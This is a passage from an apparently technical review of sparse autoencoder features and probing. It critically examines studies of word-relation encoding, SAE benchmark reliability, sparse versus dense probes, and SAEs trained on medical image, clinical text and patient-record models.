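High accuracy with $k = 1$ means that a single feature matches the concept well. Low accuracy has several possible causes, including absorption. Suppose 100 of 200 clinical notes concern pneumonia. The general pneumonia feature is active on 60 of them, a bacterial feature on another 30, and a viral feature on the last 10. A probe on the general feature alone classifies 160 notes (80%) correctly, while a probe on all three classifies every note correctly. The accuracy gap between probes on few and many features therefore measures how widely the SAE has spread a concept, not how much of it the SAE has lost.

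With access to every feature, a sparse probe can do anything that a linear probe on the reconstruction can do, because

$$w \cdot \hat{x} = w \cdot b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_j z_j \,(w \cdot d_j)$$

A linear probe on SAE features can reproduce the output of a dense probe with weights $w$ on the SAE's reconstruction by using $w \cdot d_j$ as the weight of feature $j$, where $d_j$ is that feature's decoder direction. Because the encoder is not linear, the sparse probe can sometimes also separate classes that a linear probe on the dense vectors cannot. Suppose the dense vectors place low, normal and high body temperature at −1, 0 and 1 along one direction. No single threshold on that direction separates "normal" from both of the others. If the SAE has one feature for low temperature and one for high, a sparse probe can recognise a normal temperature when both are inactive.

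In an intervention, researchers change some features and measure the effect on an output computed from them. If the output is the model's next-token prediction, an effect shows that later layers respond to the features, as with the "short" feature in the spelling task. If the output comes from a probe, an effect shows only which features the probe relies on. For a linear probe, the effect can be calculated without an experiment, because setting the features in $S$ to zero lowers the score by exactly $\sum_{j \in S} v_j z_j$.

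### Synonyms, antonyms and is-a links

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, used both methods to study relations between words. They took 1,000 pairs from WordNet for each of four relations: synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms (more general words, such as "animal" for "dog") and hyponyms (more specific words, such as "beagle" for "dog"). They added 1,000 random pairs and put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "The word A relates to B", which gave 15,000 inputs. No word appeared in both the training and test sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorising that "animal" is usually a hypernym.

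They averaged each model's activations over all the tokens in a sentence and trained a five-way linear probe at every layer. The table gives the accuracy for each relation at its best layer; random guessing would score 0.20.

| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Hyponymy | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Hypernymy | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Synonymy | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
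| Random pairs | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

All four relations are clearly readable from the dense activations, and more so in the larger models. The best layers varied, but most of the signal was around the middle of each model. Diera and Scherp report the same order of difficulty in all three models, but the order of the last two relations, hypernymy and synonymy, is doubtful. On Llama, they differ by only 0.01 at their best layers, and hypernymy is harder when averaged over all layers (0.66 compared with 0.72). The published margins of error, about 0.03 for these two, also seem too small. They match the margins expected from 600 independent test sentences per relation, but each relation has only 200 test pairs, each used in three sentences. With 200 independent examples, the margin would be about 0.06.

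Some of the accuracy may come from cues other than the relations. WordNet has no is-a links between adjectives, so the adjectives, 11% of the dataset, must all be in the other classes. Many antonyms, such as "formal" and "informal", also differ only by a prefix, which could partly explain why antonymy is the easiest relation to detect.

The results were very different when Diera and Scherp used cosine similarity to compare the vectors of words from the synonym and antonym pairs, this time without the sentences. In GPT-2 and Llama, the average cosines were close to 1 at most of the layers they examined, whichever groups the words came from. They conclude that specific activations encode the relations and that overall similarity does not reveal them. The choice of measure matters a great deal here, as it did for the water words of Cowley and colleagues. But cosines this high usually mean that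 all the vectors share a large component. If two perpendicular vectors of length 1 both gain the same extra component of length 5, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.96. Subtracting the average vector first would be a fairer test of whether similarity separates synonyms from antonyms.

### Reversing the order of the words

Hypernymy and hyponymy are the same relation read in opposite directions, so swapping the two words should turn one into the other. Diera and Scherp swapped the words in the test pairs, inverted the labels and measured the probe's accuracy again. On Llama, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 for hypernym pairs and from 0.89 to 0.65 for hyponym pairs. On the smaller models, it fell by 8 to 9 points for hypernym pairs and 24 to 29 points for hyponym pairs. They conclude that language models represent the two directions unevenly, with hypernymy represented more robustly.

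The paper labels hypernymy inconsistently. In its table of examples, "dog → animal" is hypernymy, with the general word second, but in its description of the reversal test, "The word animal relates to dog" is hypernymy, with the general word first. The test probably used the same labels as the training data, since a probe trained with the opposite labels could not have scored 0.88 and 0.89 on the original order. The most likely explanation is an error in one of the two descriptions. If the error is in the table, "hypernymy" and "hyponymy" have swapped meanings throughout the results. The published code should show which description is right.

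The conclusion about hypernymy has another problem. According to the caption of the results table, a reversed hyponym pair counts as correct only if the probe classifies it as hypernymy. The score of 0.65 therefore measures how well the probe recognised hypernymy in pairs that began as hyponyms, and 0.81 measures how well it recognised hyponymy in pairs that began as hypernyms. After reversal, the probe recognised hypernymy less well than hyponymy. The two sets also contained different pairs, so the gap could come from their vocabulary rather than from the direction of the link.

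Both scores suggest that the probe detects direction fairly well in Llama. A probe that ignored word order would give each pair the same label after reversal. If it labeled 89% of the hyponym pairs correctly at one layer, it could label at most 11% of them correctly at that layer after reversal. The comparison is rough because the best layer often differed between the two orders, but 65% is still far above 11%.

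### Injecting and removing features

For the sparse part of the study, Diera and Scherp used existing SAEs with 32,768 features. They trained a linear probe on the sparse codes and, for each relation, selected the features with the largest weights, positive or negative: 256 features for Llama and 296 for each of the smaller models. They then injected these features into random pairs, and separately set them to zero in pairs that had the relation. To measure the effect, they used the probe's margin, the score of the target relation $t$ minus that of its strongest rival:

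$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}_t - \max_{c \,\notin\, \{t,\ \mathrm{random}\}} \mathrm{logit}_c$$

The next table gives the results for Llama at the layers with the largest effects. The margins are in standardised units. "Switched" is the net share of random pairs that moved to the target relation. "Lost" is the share of all pairs with the relation that the probe classified correctly before the removal but not after.

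| Relation | Margin after injection | Switched | Margin after removal | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | +2.14 | 0.66 | −0.35 | 0.24 |
| Antonymy | +1.88 | 0.79 | −0.49 | 0.62 |
| Hypernymy | +3.07 | 0.69 | −0.18 | 0.35 |
| Hyponymy | +2.97 | 0.75 | −0.94 | 0.41 |

Effects were much weaker in the smaller models, where injection switched at most 25% of random pairs in Pythia and 9% in GPT-2. On Llama, the results partly held with other wording. With the sentence "A occurs with B", the average share of pairs switched fell from 72% to 48%, while the share lost after removal rose from 40% to 56%. With only the two words as input, 70% were switched and 53% were lost after removal.

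Diera and Scherp infer that Llama stores hypernymy redundantly across many features, so that removing some of them does little damage, while hyponymy depends on a compact set of features. In support of this, removal reduced the margin for hyponymy about five times as much as for hypernymy. The difference was in the same direction in both smaller models.

The shares of lost pairs are much closer, however, at 0.35 for hypernymy and 0.41 for hyponymy. This can happen if the probe's margins were smaller for hypernym pairs before the removal. A hypernym pair with a margin of 0.1 is lost after a fall of 0.18, while a hyponym pair with a margin of 1 is still classified correctly after a fall of 0.94. A pair also counts as lost only if the probe classified it correctly before the removal, and hypernymy was probably harder for the sparse probe, as it was for the dense one. If the sparse probe started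 with the dense probe's best accuracies, 47% of the correctly classified hypernym pairs and 49% of the correctly classified hyponym pairs were lost, which would make hypernymy only slightly more robust by this measure.

A small change in margin can also occur without redundancy. Because the selection ignores the sign of the weights, it includes features that count against the relation. Suppose one selected feature adds 3 to the score of a hypernym pair and another subtracts 2.5. Removing both lowers the score by only 0.5, even if no other feature encodes the relation. The word "compact" is also hard to justify, because the experiment removed the same number of features for every relation. A better test would remove features one at a time, starting with the most helpful, and compare how many must be removed before each relation disappears.

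The design is also somewhat circular. The researchers used the same probe to choose the features and to score the effect of changing them, so large effects were almost guaranteed. As a control, they intervened on equal numbers of random features and found effects less than a tenth as large. But random features mostly have small weights in the probe, so they would have small effects even if the probe had learned nothing about the relations. Features chosen using a probe trained on shuffled labels would be a stricter control.

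Diera and Scherp acknowledge that they did not measure any effect on the model's output. Their results show that sparse features can change how a probe classifies word relations in Llama, but not that Llama uses these features when it answers whether a dog is an animal. They also omitted thematic relations, so we can't tell from their study whether the features for a drug and the disease it treats behave like those for a parent and child.

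### Other removal tests scored by probes

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included similar tests in *SAEBench*, a collection of evaluations that they applied to more than 200 SAEs. One test, targeted probe perturbation, trains a probe for each class in a group, such as four professions. It then sets to zero the features that matter most to one class's probe and measures how much more that probe's performance drops than the others'. A high score should mean that the SAE represents the classes with separate features.

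*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked these scores on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. About two thirds of the features form trees in which a child is active only with its parent and never with a sibling. The paper measured how closely the decoder directions of 35 SAEs, of five types, matched the true feature directions. When the perturbation test removed 10 features for each class in a group of four siblings, its score had almost no correlation with this match (−0.03). With 500 features, the correlation rose to 0.60, but in real SAEs for Gemma-2-2B the 500-feature score fell as training went on. A related removal test scored an SAE with perfect features below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

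Diera and Scherp's measures differ from these in detail, so the audit does not refute their results. But it is a reason to be cautious about any ranking of siblings or relations that depends on removing features and measuring the effect with a probe.

Probing without removal did better in the same audit. For concepts that corresponded to one known feature, its accuracy with a single feature had a correlation of 0.70 with the true match. But with 16 features, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, while the average cosine between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE can therefore support almost perfect detection even when its directions are quite wrong, and maps of decoder directions would contain those errors.

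### Accuracy with few and many features

Diera and Scherp do not directly compare the accuracy of sparse and dense probes, but several larger studies do so for single concepts, such as the topic of a text or the profession of the person it describes.

Karvonen and colleagues tested probes with one, two and five features on 35 yes-or-no tasks. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, probes on every SAE clearly beat the 0.65 scored by a probe that used equally few coordinates of the residual stream. This is a weak baseline, because individual coordinates have little meaning. The result shows that SAE features match human concepts better than raw coordinates do, but a probe on the whole dense vector is the more natural comparison. Accuracy varied little between types and sizes of SAE.

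The gain from adding features depends on the tasks. For one SAE with about 65,000 features, Chanin measured an average accuracy of 0.72 with one feature and 0.85 with five on the SAEBench tasks. On a broader set of 113 tasks, the figures were 0.76 and 0.80.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled those 113 tasks, which range from spotting front-page headlines to recognising types of cancer. They used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and usually read only the last token of each text. The sparse probes used 16 or 128 features, chosen by the difference in average activation between the two classes. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

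On almost every task, the sparse probes improved as they gained features, and SAEs with more active features per token did better. Dictionary size mattered little. But even the best sparse probes had a lower average AUC than logistic regression on the dense activations.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether sparse probes would help someone who already had good dense methods. For each task, they chose the method with the best score on validation data, then recorded its AUC on separate test data. When they added sparse probes to the five dense methods they could choose from, they selected a sparse probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar.

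*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compares sparse and dense probes on eight text datasets, using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 16,384 features. Both types of probe reached an average accuracy of 92.21%. A third method was more accurate. It learns a dictionary as an SAE does, but finds each sparse code by repeated optimisation instead of a single pass through an encoder. Much of the accuracy that SAEs lose in probing may therefore be due to the encoder rather than to sparsity itself.

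Dense probes also need controls, because a few very large components can dominate the residual stream. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares sparse probes with probes on the full activation, on the activation without its largest principal component, and on that component alone. It also includes probes on 20 randomly chosen active features, to show how much of a sparse probe's accuracy depends on which features it uses.

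### Scarce, noisy and shifted data

Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse probes brought no average improvement when training labels were scarce, imbalanced or noisy. They used training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels at random. Sparse features might have helped most when labels were scarce, because a dense probe must learn thousands of weights, while a handful of examples should be enough to find one feature that already matches the concept.

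SAE features looked more promising on one dataset with real labeling errors. Its labels record whether English sentences are grammatical, and a single SAE feature that responds to ungrammatical text often disagreed with them. Three language models rechecked 1,000 sentences, and their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. On the contradicted sentences, the single feature agreed with the vote much more often than the dense probe did, with a 128-feature probe in between. The probes had learned from the faulty labels, which a single feature has little capacity to fit. But the corrected labels came from language models, which may have the same biases about grammar as the feature, and all three methods were about equally accurate across all 1,000 sentences.

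The tests on shifted data are the most relevant to ontologies. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on eight tasks and then changed the test texts, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Dense probes generally performed better on the changed texts. In one task, a feature described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the English phrase with an AUC above 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the texts were in French. The feature was not active on the French translation of the phrase, and it was less active on each of the other translations than on the English.

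To check whether the sparse probe had relied on irrelevant features, the researchers had a language model rank the features by relevance and removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it. The main problem was that the relevant feature represented an English expression more than the concept of a living room.

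Such differences do not matter in an ontology, where synonyms and translations of a term count as one concept. If SAE features for diseases depend on wording as much as the living-room feature did, the sparse codes of two synonyms could be too far apart to pass an ontology test, even when their dense vectors are close.

### The choice of baseline

Some earlier work had found an advantage for sparse probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that it came from combining information over a whole text, and they tested this on 60 of their tasks. Taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text raised the share of tasks on which the sparse probe outperformed the dense probe from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they gave the dense probe a comparable advantage by letting it learn which tokens to weight most.

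Clinical notes are long and mention a diagnosis in only a few places. If a sparse probe uses the whole note and a dense probe uses only its last token, comparing them would mostly measure the effect of that difference in input.

### Discovering concepts and detecting them

Peng and colleagues accept most of the negative results but argue that they concern the wrong use of SAEs. In detection and steering, the researcher starts with a concept and either checks whether a text contains it or tries to make a model produce text about it. In discovery, the researcher starts with a question and doesn't yet know which concepts will answer it.

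They make the same distinction for AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues. Four simpler methods detected its 500 chosen concepts better than an SAE did, and prompting and fine-tuning were also better than the SAE at steering. These results and those of Kantamneni and colleagues led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to reduce its work on SAEs.

Peng and colleagues cite, as one success, a study of what makes people click on news headlines. The study trained an SAE on headline embeddings, selected the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about protest attract more readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting of a language model. Peng and colleagues also cite an analysis, using a closely related method, that found a feature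 for "rabbit" active before a model began the line of verse that would end with that word. Researchers probably would not have thought to test for this feature in advance.

According to Peng and colleagues, unreliable features do less harm in discovery because researchers can check a concept without the SAE once they have a name for it. They can label the headlines for protest directly and see whether the pattern holds. This check guards against false discoveries better than against missed ones. Suppose a feature described as "pneumonia" predicts hospital readmission, but absorption has left it active only on notes that don't specify the cause. If researchers label all the notes for pneumonia, the link may vanish, and they would drop a hypothesis that was true of pneumonia with no specified cause.

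Peng and colleagues explain why SAEs do worse at detection by pointing out that the reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. This can't be the whole explanation, because the optimised codes in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* are also computed from the dense activations, yet they gave better probes. A linear probe's performance depends on how accessible the information is as well as how much of it remains.

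The two uses also overlap more than the argument suggests. Kantamneni and colleagues first noticed the faulty grammar labels through an SAE feature, then found that a dense probe could expose them too. They still see one advantage for the SAE, which can divide the signal into several features that researchers can inspect separately, while a dense probe yields a single direction for a task. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider detection and steering the more important problems, and they mention newer work in which SAEs do better at both.

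Comparing an SAE with an ontology is closer to detection than to discovery, since SNOMED CT supplies the concepts and relations in advance. The argument that SAEs are useful for discovery therefore doesn't excuse an SAE that fails this test, though it does give a reason to look at what the SAE contains instead. For example, a group of features for the wording of X-ray reports would count as noise in a comparison with SNOMED CT, but could help a researcher study how hospitals document pneumonia.

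## What autoencoders find in medical and scientific models

Researchers have trained SAEs on medical language models, image models and models of patient records, mostly without showing the SAE an ontology. To compare the features with medical knowledge, some gave single features a medical name, and some used features to predict diagnosis codes. A stricter comparison would check whether the relations between features match those in an ontology. An SAE could have a well-named feature for every disease and predict every ICD code, yet its sparse codes for bacterial and viral pneumonia could be no more similar than those for pneumonia and a broken wrist.

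### Named features in medical images

In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 8,192 features on MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. MedGemma, Google's medical model for images and text, named each feature from the X-rays that activated it most. It was then tested on using the name to tell activating X-rays from others, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was above 70% for 21 different names. When the researchers repeated the procedure on the 512 coordinates of MedCLIP's dense vectors, only two names reached that level.

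The SAE had 16 times as many candidates, though. Across all coordinates and all features that were ever active, the success rate was about 0.4% for both. The researchers also measured how evenly each feature's correlations were spread over the dataset's diagnostic labels. SAE features were slightly more specific, with an average entropy of 2.25 bits compared with 2.38 for dense coordinates, which corresponds to an even spread over about 4.8 and 5.2 labels.

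Many of the names combine several findings. For example, "pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" describes fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart, which are conceptually linked because both are common in heart failure. Four of the 21 names describe fluid around the right lung with different details, which looks like feature splitting.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used 909,873 CT and MRI images. They trained SAEs on the embeddings of BiomedParse, a medical image model, and DINOv3, a general one. As a control, they also trained SAEs on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. The task was to predict labels such as which organs an image shows:

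| Image model | AUC of dense embeddings | Share recovered by the best SAE setting | Share recovered by 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.907 | 90.2% | 87.8% |
| DINOv3 | 0.912 | 93.0% | 82.4% |

These percentages overstate performance because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. If they are simple ratios, the SAE for BiomedParse scored about 0.82, which is 78% of the dense embeddings' advantage over guessing. The network with random weights scored between 0.61 and 0.65, which would count as recovering 67% to 72% by the same simple ratio. Its lower score still shows that the trained networks' features reflect learning, because SAEs reconstructed some of its embeddings almost as well as the trained network's (R² up to 0.915 for the random network and 0.941 for the trained one). Good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that the features are meaningful.

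Wesp and colleagues also had MedGemma describe the 250 features per model that responded most consistently to particular organs. A second copy of MedGemma then picked the right description out of five for 56% of the BiomedParse features and 68% of the DINOv3 features, compared with 20% for guessing. Features from DINOv3, the general model, were thus easier to name than those from BiomedParse, the medical one. The features captured anatomy, type of scan, viewing angle and patient characteristics. The dataset covers only normal anatomy, so the study provides no evidence about how SAEs represent diseases. Wesp and colleagues used a nested design with four dictionary sizes, but did not check whether the smallest dictionary contained broader anatomical concepts than the largest.

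*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* applies a similar nested design to MAIRA-2, a radiology model that handles images and text. It again names features automatically, and reports ones for medical devices and other clinical concepts.

### Dictionaries trained only on medical text

A general-purpose SAE may have little capacity to represent uncommon diseases. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, therefore trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B only on medical text. The text consisted of about 195,000 questions and answers, 94% of them from one set of medical entrance exams. At layer 20, these SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size. Their features included one for infectious mononucleosis and one for taste sensations, and both automated and human raters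 judged the features easier to interpret than Gemma Scope's medical features.

Some of the gain in reconstruction is unsurprising, because an SAE usually does best on the kind of text it was trained on, and exam questions in a uniform format are fairly predictable. The main comparison is also between two kinds of SAE, so we can't tell from it how either performs against the dense activations.

O'Neill and colleagues also expected medical training to reduce splitting and absorption. The two-concept model of absorption suggests the opposite, because absorbing the parent concept reduces the sparsity penalty more when the child concept is more frequent. If bacterial pneumonia is a hundred times as common in medical text as in general text, absorbing its parent reduces the penalty per token by a hundred times as much. A medical dictionary may therefore have features for more diseases but fewer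 features that activate on a whole family of them.

### A dictionary for ICD coding

Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) linked SAE features to ICD codes in *Beyond Label Attention*. Software that assigns these codes usually explains its choices by label attention, which highlights the words that mattered most for a code. It sometimes highlights words such as "and" that seem unrelated to the diagnosis. To look for hidden medical content in such words, the researchers trained an SAE on the token vectors of a medical language model with 110 million parameters, using 38,427 hospital notes from the MIMIC-III database.

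To link a feature to codes, the researchers subtracted its contribution from a token's vector and recorded which codes became less probable. In one note, the word "and" was highlighted for a postoperative wound infection, and its vector contained a feature related to poor wound healing. Attention could have added this feature from nearby words. When a function word was highlighted for a code, that code was among the ten linked to one of the word's strongest features 91% of the time.

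This result is about prediction, and a high score was likely because the links came from the same coding model that had highlighted the words, and apparently from the same notes. But the SAE did better than principal components, independent components, the raw dense coordinates and a random encoder. Removing its features from highlighted words also lowered the probability of the intended code and had little effect on other codes. These results don't show whether codes that are close in the ICD have similar features.

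### Predicting ICD chapters in eleven language models

*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison between language models and the ICD. The researchers used 8,617 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the same hospital database, and eleven Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Medical coders had assigned each note a main ICD-9 code, and the researchers kept only the code's chapter, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. For each of the 17 chapters, they selected the SAE features that best separated its notes from the rest, then tested those features on notes from other patients.

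At the best layer, single features identified a chapter with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. Logistic regression on the whole dense vector, which has thousands of coordinates, scored 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models, so the best single features did nearly as well.

It is less clear what these features detect. The researchers averaged the dense vectors over each note before encoding them, and the AUC was almost as high in the earliest layers as in later ones. An early-layer vector mostly reflects its own token, so the average over a note is close to a count of its words. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that the features respond to the clinical narrative rather than to vocabulary, because only 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten best features for a chapter were active in the Qwen models on a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction". But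 a feature for stents could be active on most heart notes and inactive on that phrase, so this result does not rule out vocabulary. Comparing the features with a classifier that only counts words would be a better test.

The features transferred to questions written by patients, where those from the Qwen models kept 45% to 86% of the advantage over guessing that they had on hospital notes. A feature with an AUC of 0.90 on the notes would score about 0.68 to 0.84 on the questions.

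The researchers then tested whether the models use this information. For each chapter $C$, they took the difference between the average sparse code of its notes and that of all other notes, and decoded it:

$$v_C = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,(\bar z_C - \bar z_{\text{other}}) = \bar{\hat x}_C - \bar{\hat x}_{\text{other}}$$

The second form follows because the decoder is linear and its offset cancels. $v_C$ is therefore a dense direction, equal to the difference between two average reconstructions. If an SAE reconstructs well, $v_C$ will be close to the difference between the average original activations, whatever features the dictionary contains. This may explain why a newly trained SAE for a medical version of Qwen gave similar directions (average cosine 0.835), even though individual features often change between training runs.

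Adding $v_C$ to the residual stream should make a model more likely to choose chapter $C$ in a multiple-choice question about the note. The probability of the correct answer rose by 0.04 to 0.08 in the Qwen models and by 0.001 to 0.019 in the Gemma models. For two Gemma models, the confidence interval included zero. After subtracting the effect of random directions of the same length, no increase remained in one Gemma model, and the result was slightly negative in another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that models in both families use the directions, but the evidence is convincing only for Qwen.

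The layers where the information is easiest to read also differ from those where changing it has the most effect. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering changed the answer probabilities by up to 0.283 at the most effective layers, but by only 0.022 at others that separated the chapters about equally well. The effective layers were roughly 60% to 85% of the way through the Qwen models. In a separate test with three models, steering while the model wrote its own diagnosis added 1.1 to 2.3 correct chapters per hundred cases, whereas steering towards the wrong chapter reduced accuracy.

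### Which tokens carry the medical features

The position at which researchers read the sparse code can change what they find. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave 60 short patient stories to two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3-8B. Each model assessed how urgently each patient needed care, answering either in free text or with one of four letters. Both formats used the same stories, and the multiple-choice version only added instructions at the end.

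The researchers picked three features per layer that were active on medical text and rarely on other text. These features were active on the story in both formats, but inactive at the last token before the model chose a letter. A logistic regression on the SAE's activations over the story told emergencies from other cases with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00 in both formats, but did worse with the activations at that last token. The regression used only sparse activations, so the result doesn't show how they compare with dense ones.

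The study also reports that the medical features contributed nothing to the choice of letter, while features tied to the multiple-choice instructions accounted for over 91% of the measured contributions in the Gemma models. The medical features contributed nothing directly because they were inactive at the last token, but they may have had an indirect effect if attention had already moved the relevant information there in another form. The selected features also distinguish medicine from other subjects, which is much broader than distinguishing one disease from another. Still, someone who compared sparse codes only at the last token of a prompt could wrongly conclude that an SAE has no medical features.

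### From single events to clinical patterns

FlatASCEND is a small transformer that reads patient records as a sequence of coded events instead of words. A token can stand for a high troponin result (a sign of heart damage), a prescription for metformin or a diagnosis of sepsis. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, trained SAEs with 3,072 features at ten points in the model, with 16 features active per token. On INSPECT, a dataset of 19,000 outpatients, the features became much broader between the input and layer 6:

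| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features active on a single token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of token types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features confined to one category of event | 85.3% | 4.4% |

The INSPECT vocabulary has only 220 token types, so the average layer 6 feature was active on about one in seven of them. Sainsbury and colleagues describe this as a progression from tokens to clinical concepts. A feature can also become broad because attention adds context. For instance, a feature for patients on a ventilator could be active on almost any event in such a patient's record, including a normal sodium result.

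In layer 6, 92.2% of features had more than half of their activations in one category, such as laboratory results, drugs or diagnoses. Features could easily meet that threshold if one category made up most of the events, so the result needs to be compared with how common each category is.

The published examples mostly show conceptual relations. One feature responds to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which doctors often use together to sedate patients in intensive care. Another is most active on high troponin and also responds to high white cell counts and electrolyte replacement. A third responds to high white cell counts and antibiotics. These groupings follow patterns of illness and treatment rather than branches of a taxonomy. But the examples were selected, and only 21% of features at layer 6 reappeared across three training runs, compared with 42% at layer 0.

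### Sparse and dense predictions from patient records

Sainsbury and colleagues averaged the sparse and dense vectors over each patient's record and used the averages to predict death. They also tested a baseline that only counts tokens. The table gives the AUC for each period of observation. eICU-CRD and MIMIC-IV contain intensive-care data.

| Dataset and period observed | SAE features | Dense vectors | Token counts |
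|---|---|---|---|
| eICU-CRD, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| eICU-CRD, full record | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| MIMIC-IV, full record | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| INSPECT, first 48 hours | 0.587 | 0.630 | 0.625 |
| INSPECT, first year | 0.675 | 0.694 | 0.615 |
| INSPECT, first year, death within three years | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
| INSPECT, full record | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |

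The SAE features outperformed the dense vectors only when the probe was given the full record. A full record can include events that nearly reveal the outcome, such as an order for comfort care, and a sparse code is well suited to picking out a single such event. The dense vectors did better in every comparison that used earlier data, which is what a hospital would have when it needs a prediction. The differences for INSPECT are uncertain because there were only about three deaths in the first 48 hours and only 41 even for the three-year outcome. On MIMIC-IV, the SAE features did worse than simple token counts.

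The dense vectors predicted length of stay better than SAE features did, even on full records. On INSPECT, they explained 67% of the variance, compared with 13% for SAE features. Increasing the number of active features from 16 to 128 improved the sparse prediction of death but made that of length of stay worse than predicting the average for everyone (R² = −0.152). Sainsbury and colleagues take this to mean that sparse codes suit discrete events better than continuous quantities.

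Overfitting is another possible explanation, because the sparse probe had 3,072 weights to fit and the dense probe had only 384. The information about length of stay was probably still in the code, since reconstruction improved as the researchers allowed more active features.

The researchers also tested one conceptual relation directly. Warfarin, a blood thinner, raises the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, and FlatASCEND's simulated patients partly reproduce this effect. If features for a high INR carry the relation, removing them should weaken it. The researchers added only the change caused by the removal to the original vector, so that reconstruction errors would not disturb the model. In three of four variants of the experiment, removing these features had a larger effect than removing random features did on average, but the effect was never outside the range for random features.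 The features for a high INR may respond to the right laboratory results without the model using them to connect the drug with its effect.

### An organisation distinct from the ICD

*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, an ICML 2026 paper, applies SAEs to another transformer trained on clinical events, this time from MIMIC-IV. The researchers had a language model interpret the features and concluded that the transformer had learned a clinical ontology distinct from the ICD. They describe the features as organised by prevalence and say that some individual features may match known syndromes. Experiments that transfer activations between runs suggest that the syndrome features build on simpler features in earlier layers.

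The study also reports that feature activations align with ICD-based diagnoses the researchers had held out. This is consistent with the main claim, because features can predict ICD codes without sharing the ICD's arrangement. For example, a feature that combines fever, low blood pressure and antibiotics could predict the code for sepsis very well, even though the ICD has no category that groups a symptom with a drug.

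Some of the difference must come from the ICD's design. For example, a model that grouped lung tuberculosis with bacterial pneumonia would differ from the ICD for a good medical reason. Also, the ICD classifies diagnoses, while a stream of clinical events can include drugs and test results. A comparison with SNOMED CT would be more informative.

Frequency could explain much of the rest. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on artificial data recovered mainly the most common features, so an SAE may order concepts by prevalence regardless of what the underlying model has learned. A taxonomy would also create some of this order, because a parent concept is at least as common as any of its children. Comparing parent-child pairs with unrelated pairs of the same frequencies would separate the effect of the taxonomy from that of frequency.

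The syndrome features are the best sign of clinical structure. In nephrotic syndrome, for example, damage to the kidney's filters causes patients to lose protein in the urine, have low albumin in the blood and develop swelling. A feature for this combination would be medically meaningful, but it could also arise because the findings appear together, as in a topic model. Frequency, co-occurrence and the ICD's own design could together account for the reported pattern, so a difference from the ICD is not yet good evidence that the transformer has a better medical ontology of its own.

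### A map of features for disease risk

*Glyph* shows in more detail how medical features relate to one another. It combines abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results from 14,652 patients, with a separate model and SAE for each type of data. The SAEs produced 4,285 features. The researchers tested each feature for links to 141 diagnoses that patients received one to four years later, and kept the 397 features with at least one strong link.

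These 397 features formed neighbourhoods for liver, kidney, cardiovascular and other diseases on a map that connects features whose activations are strongly correlated. The neighbourhoods mix different types of concept. Features for fluid in the abdomen or around the lungs were close to features for low albumin, and both conditions are common in cirrhosis. Features for abnormal cholesterol were next to those for kidney disease. Grouping by body site would explain some of these placements, and complications and typical laboratory findings explain the rest.

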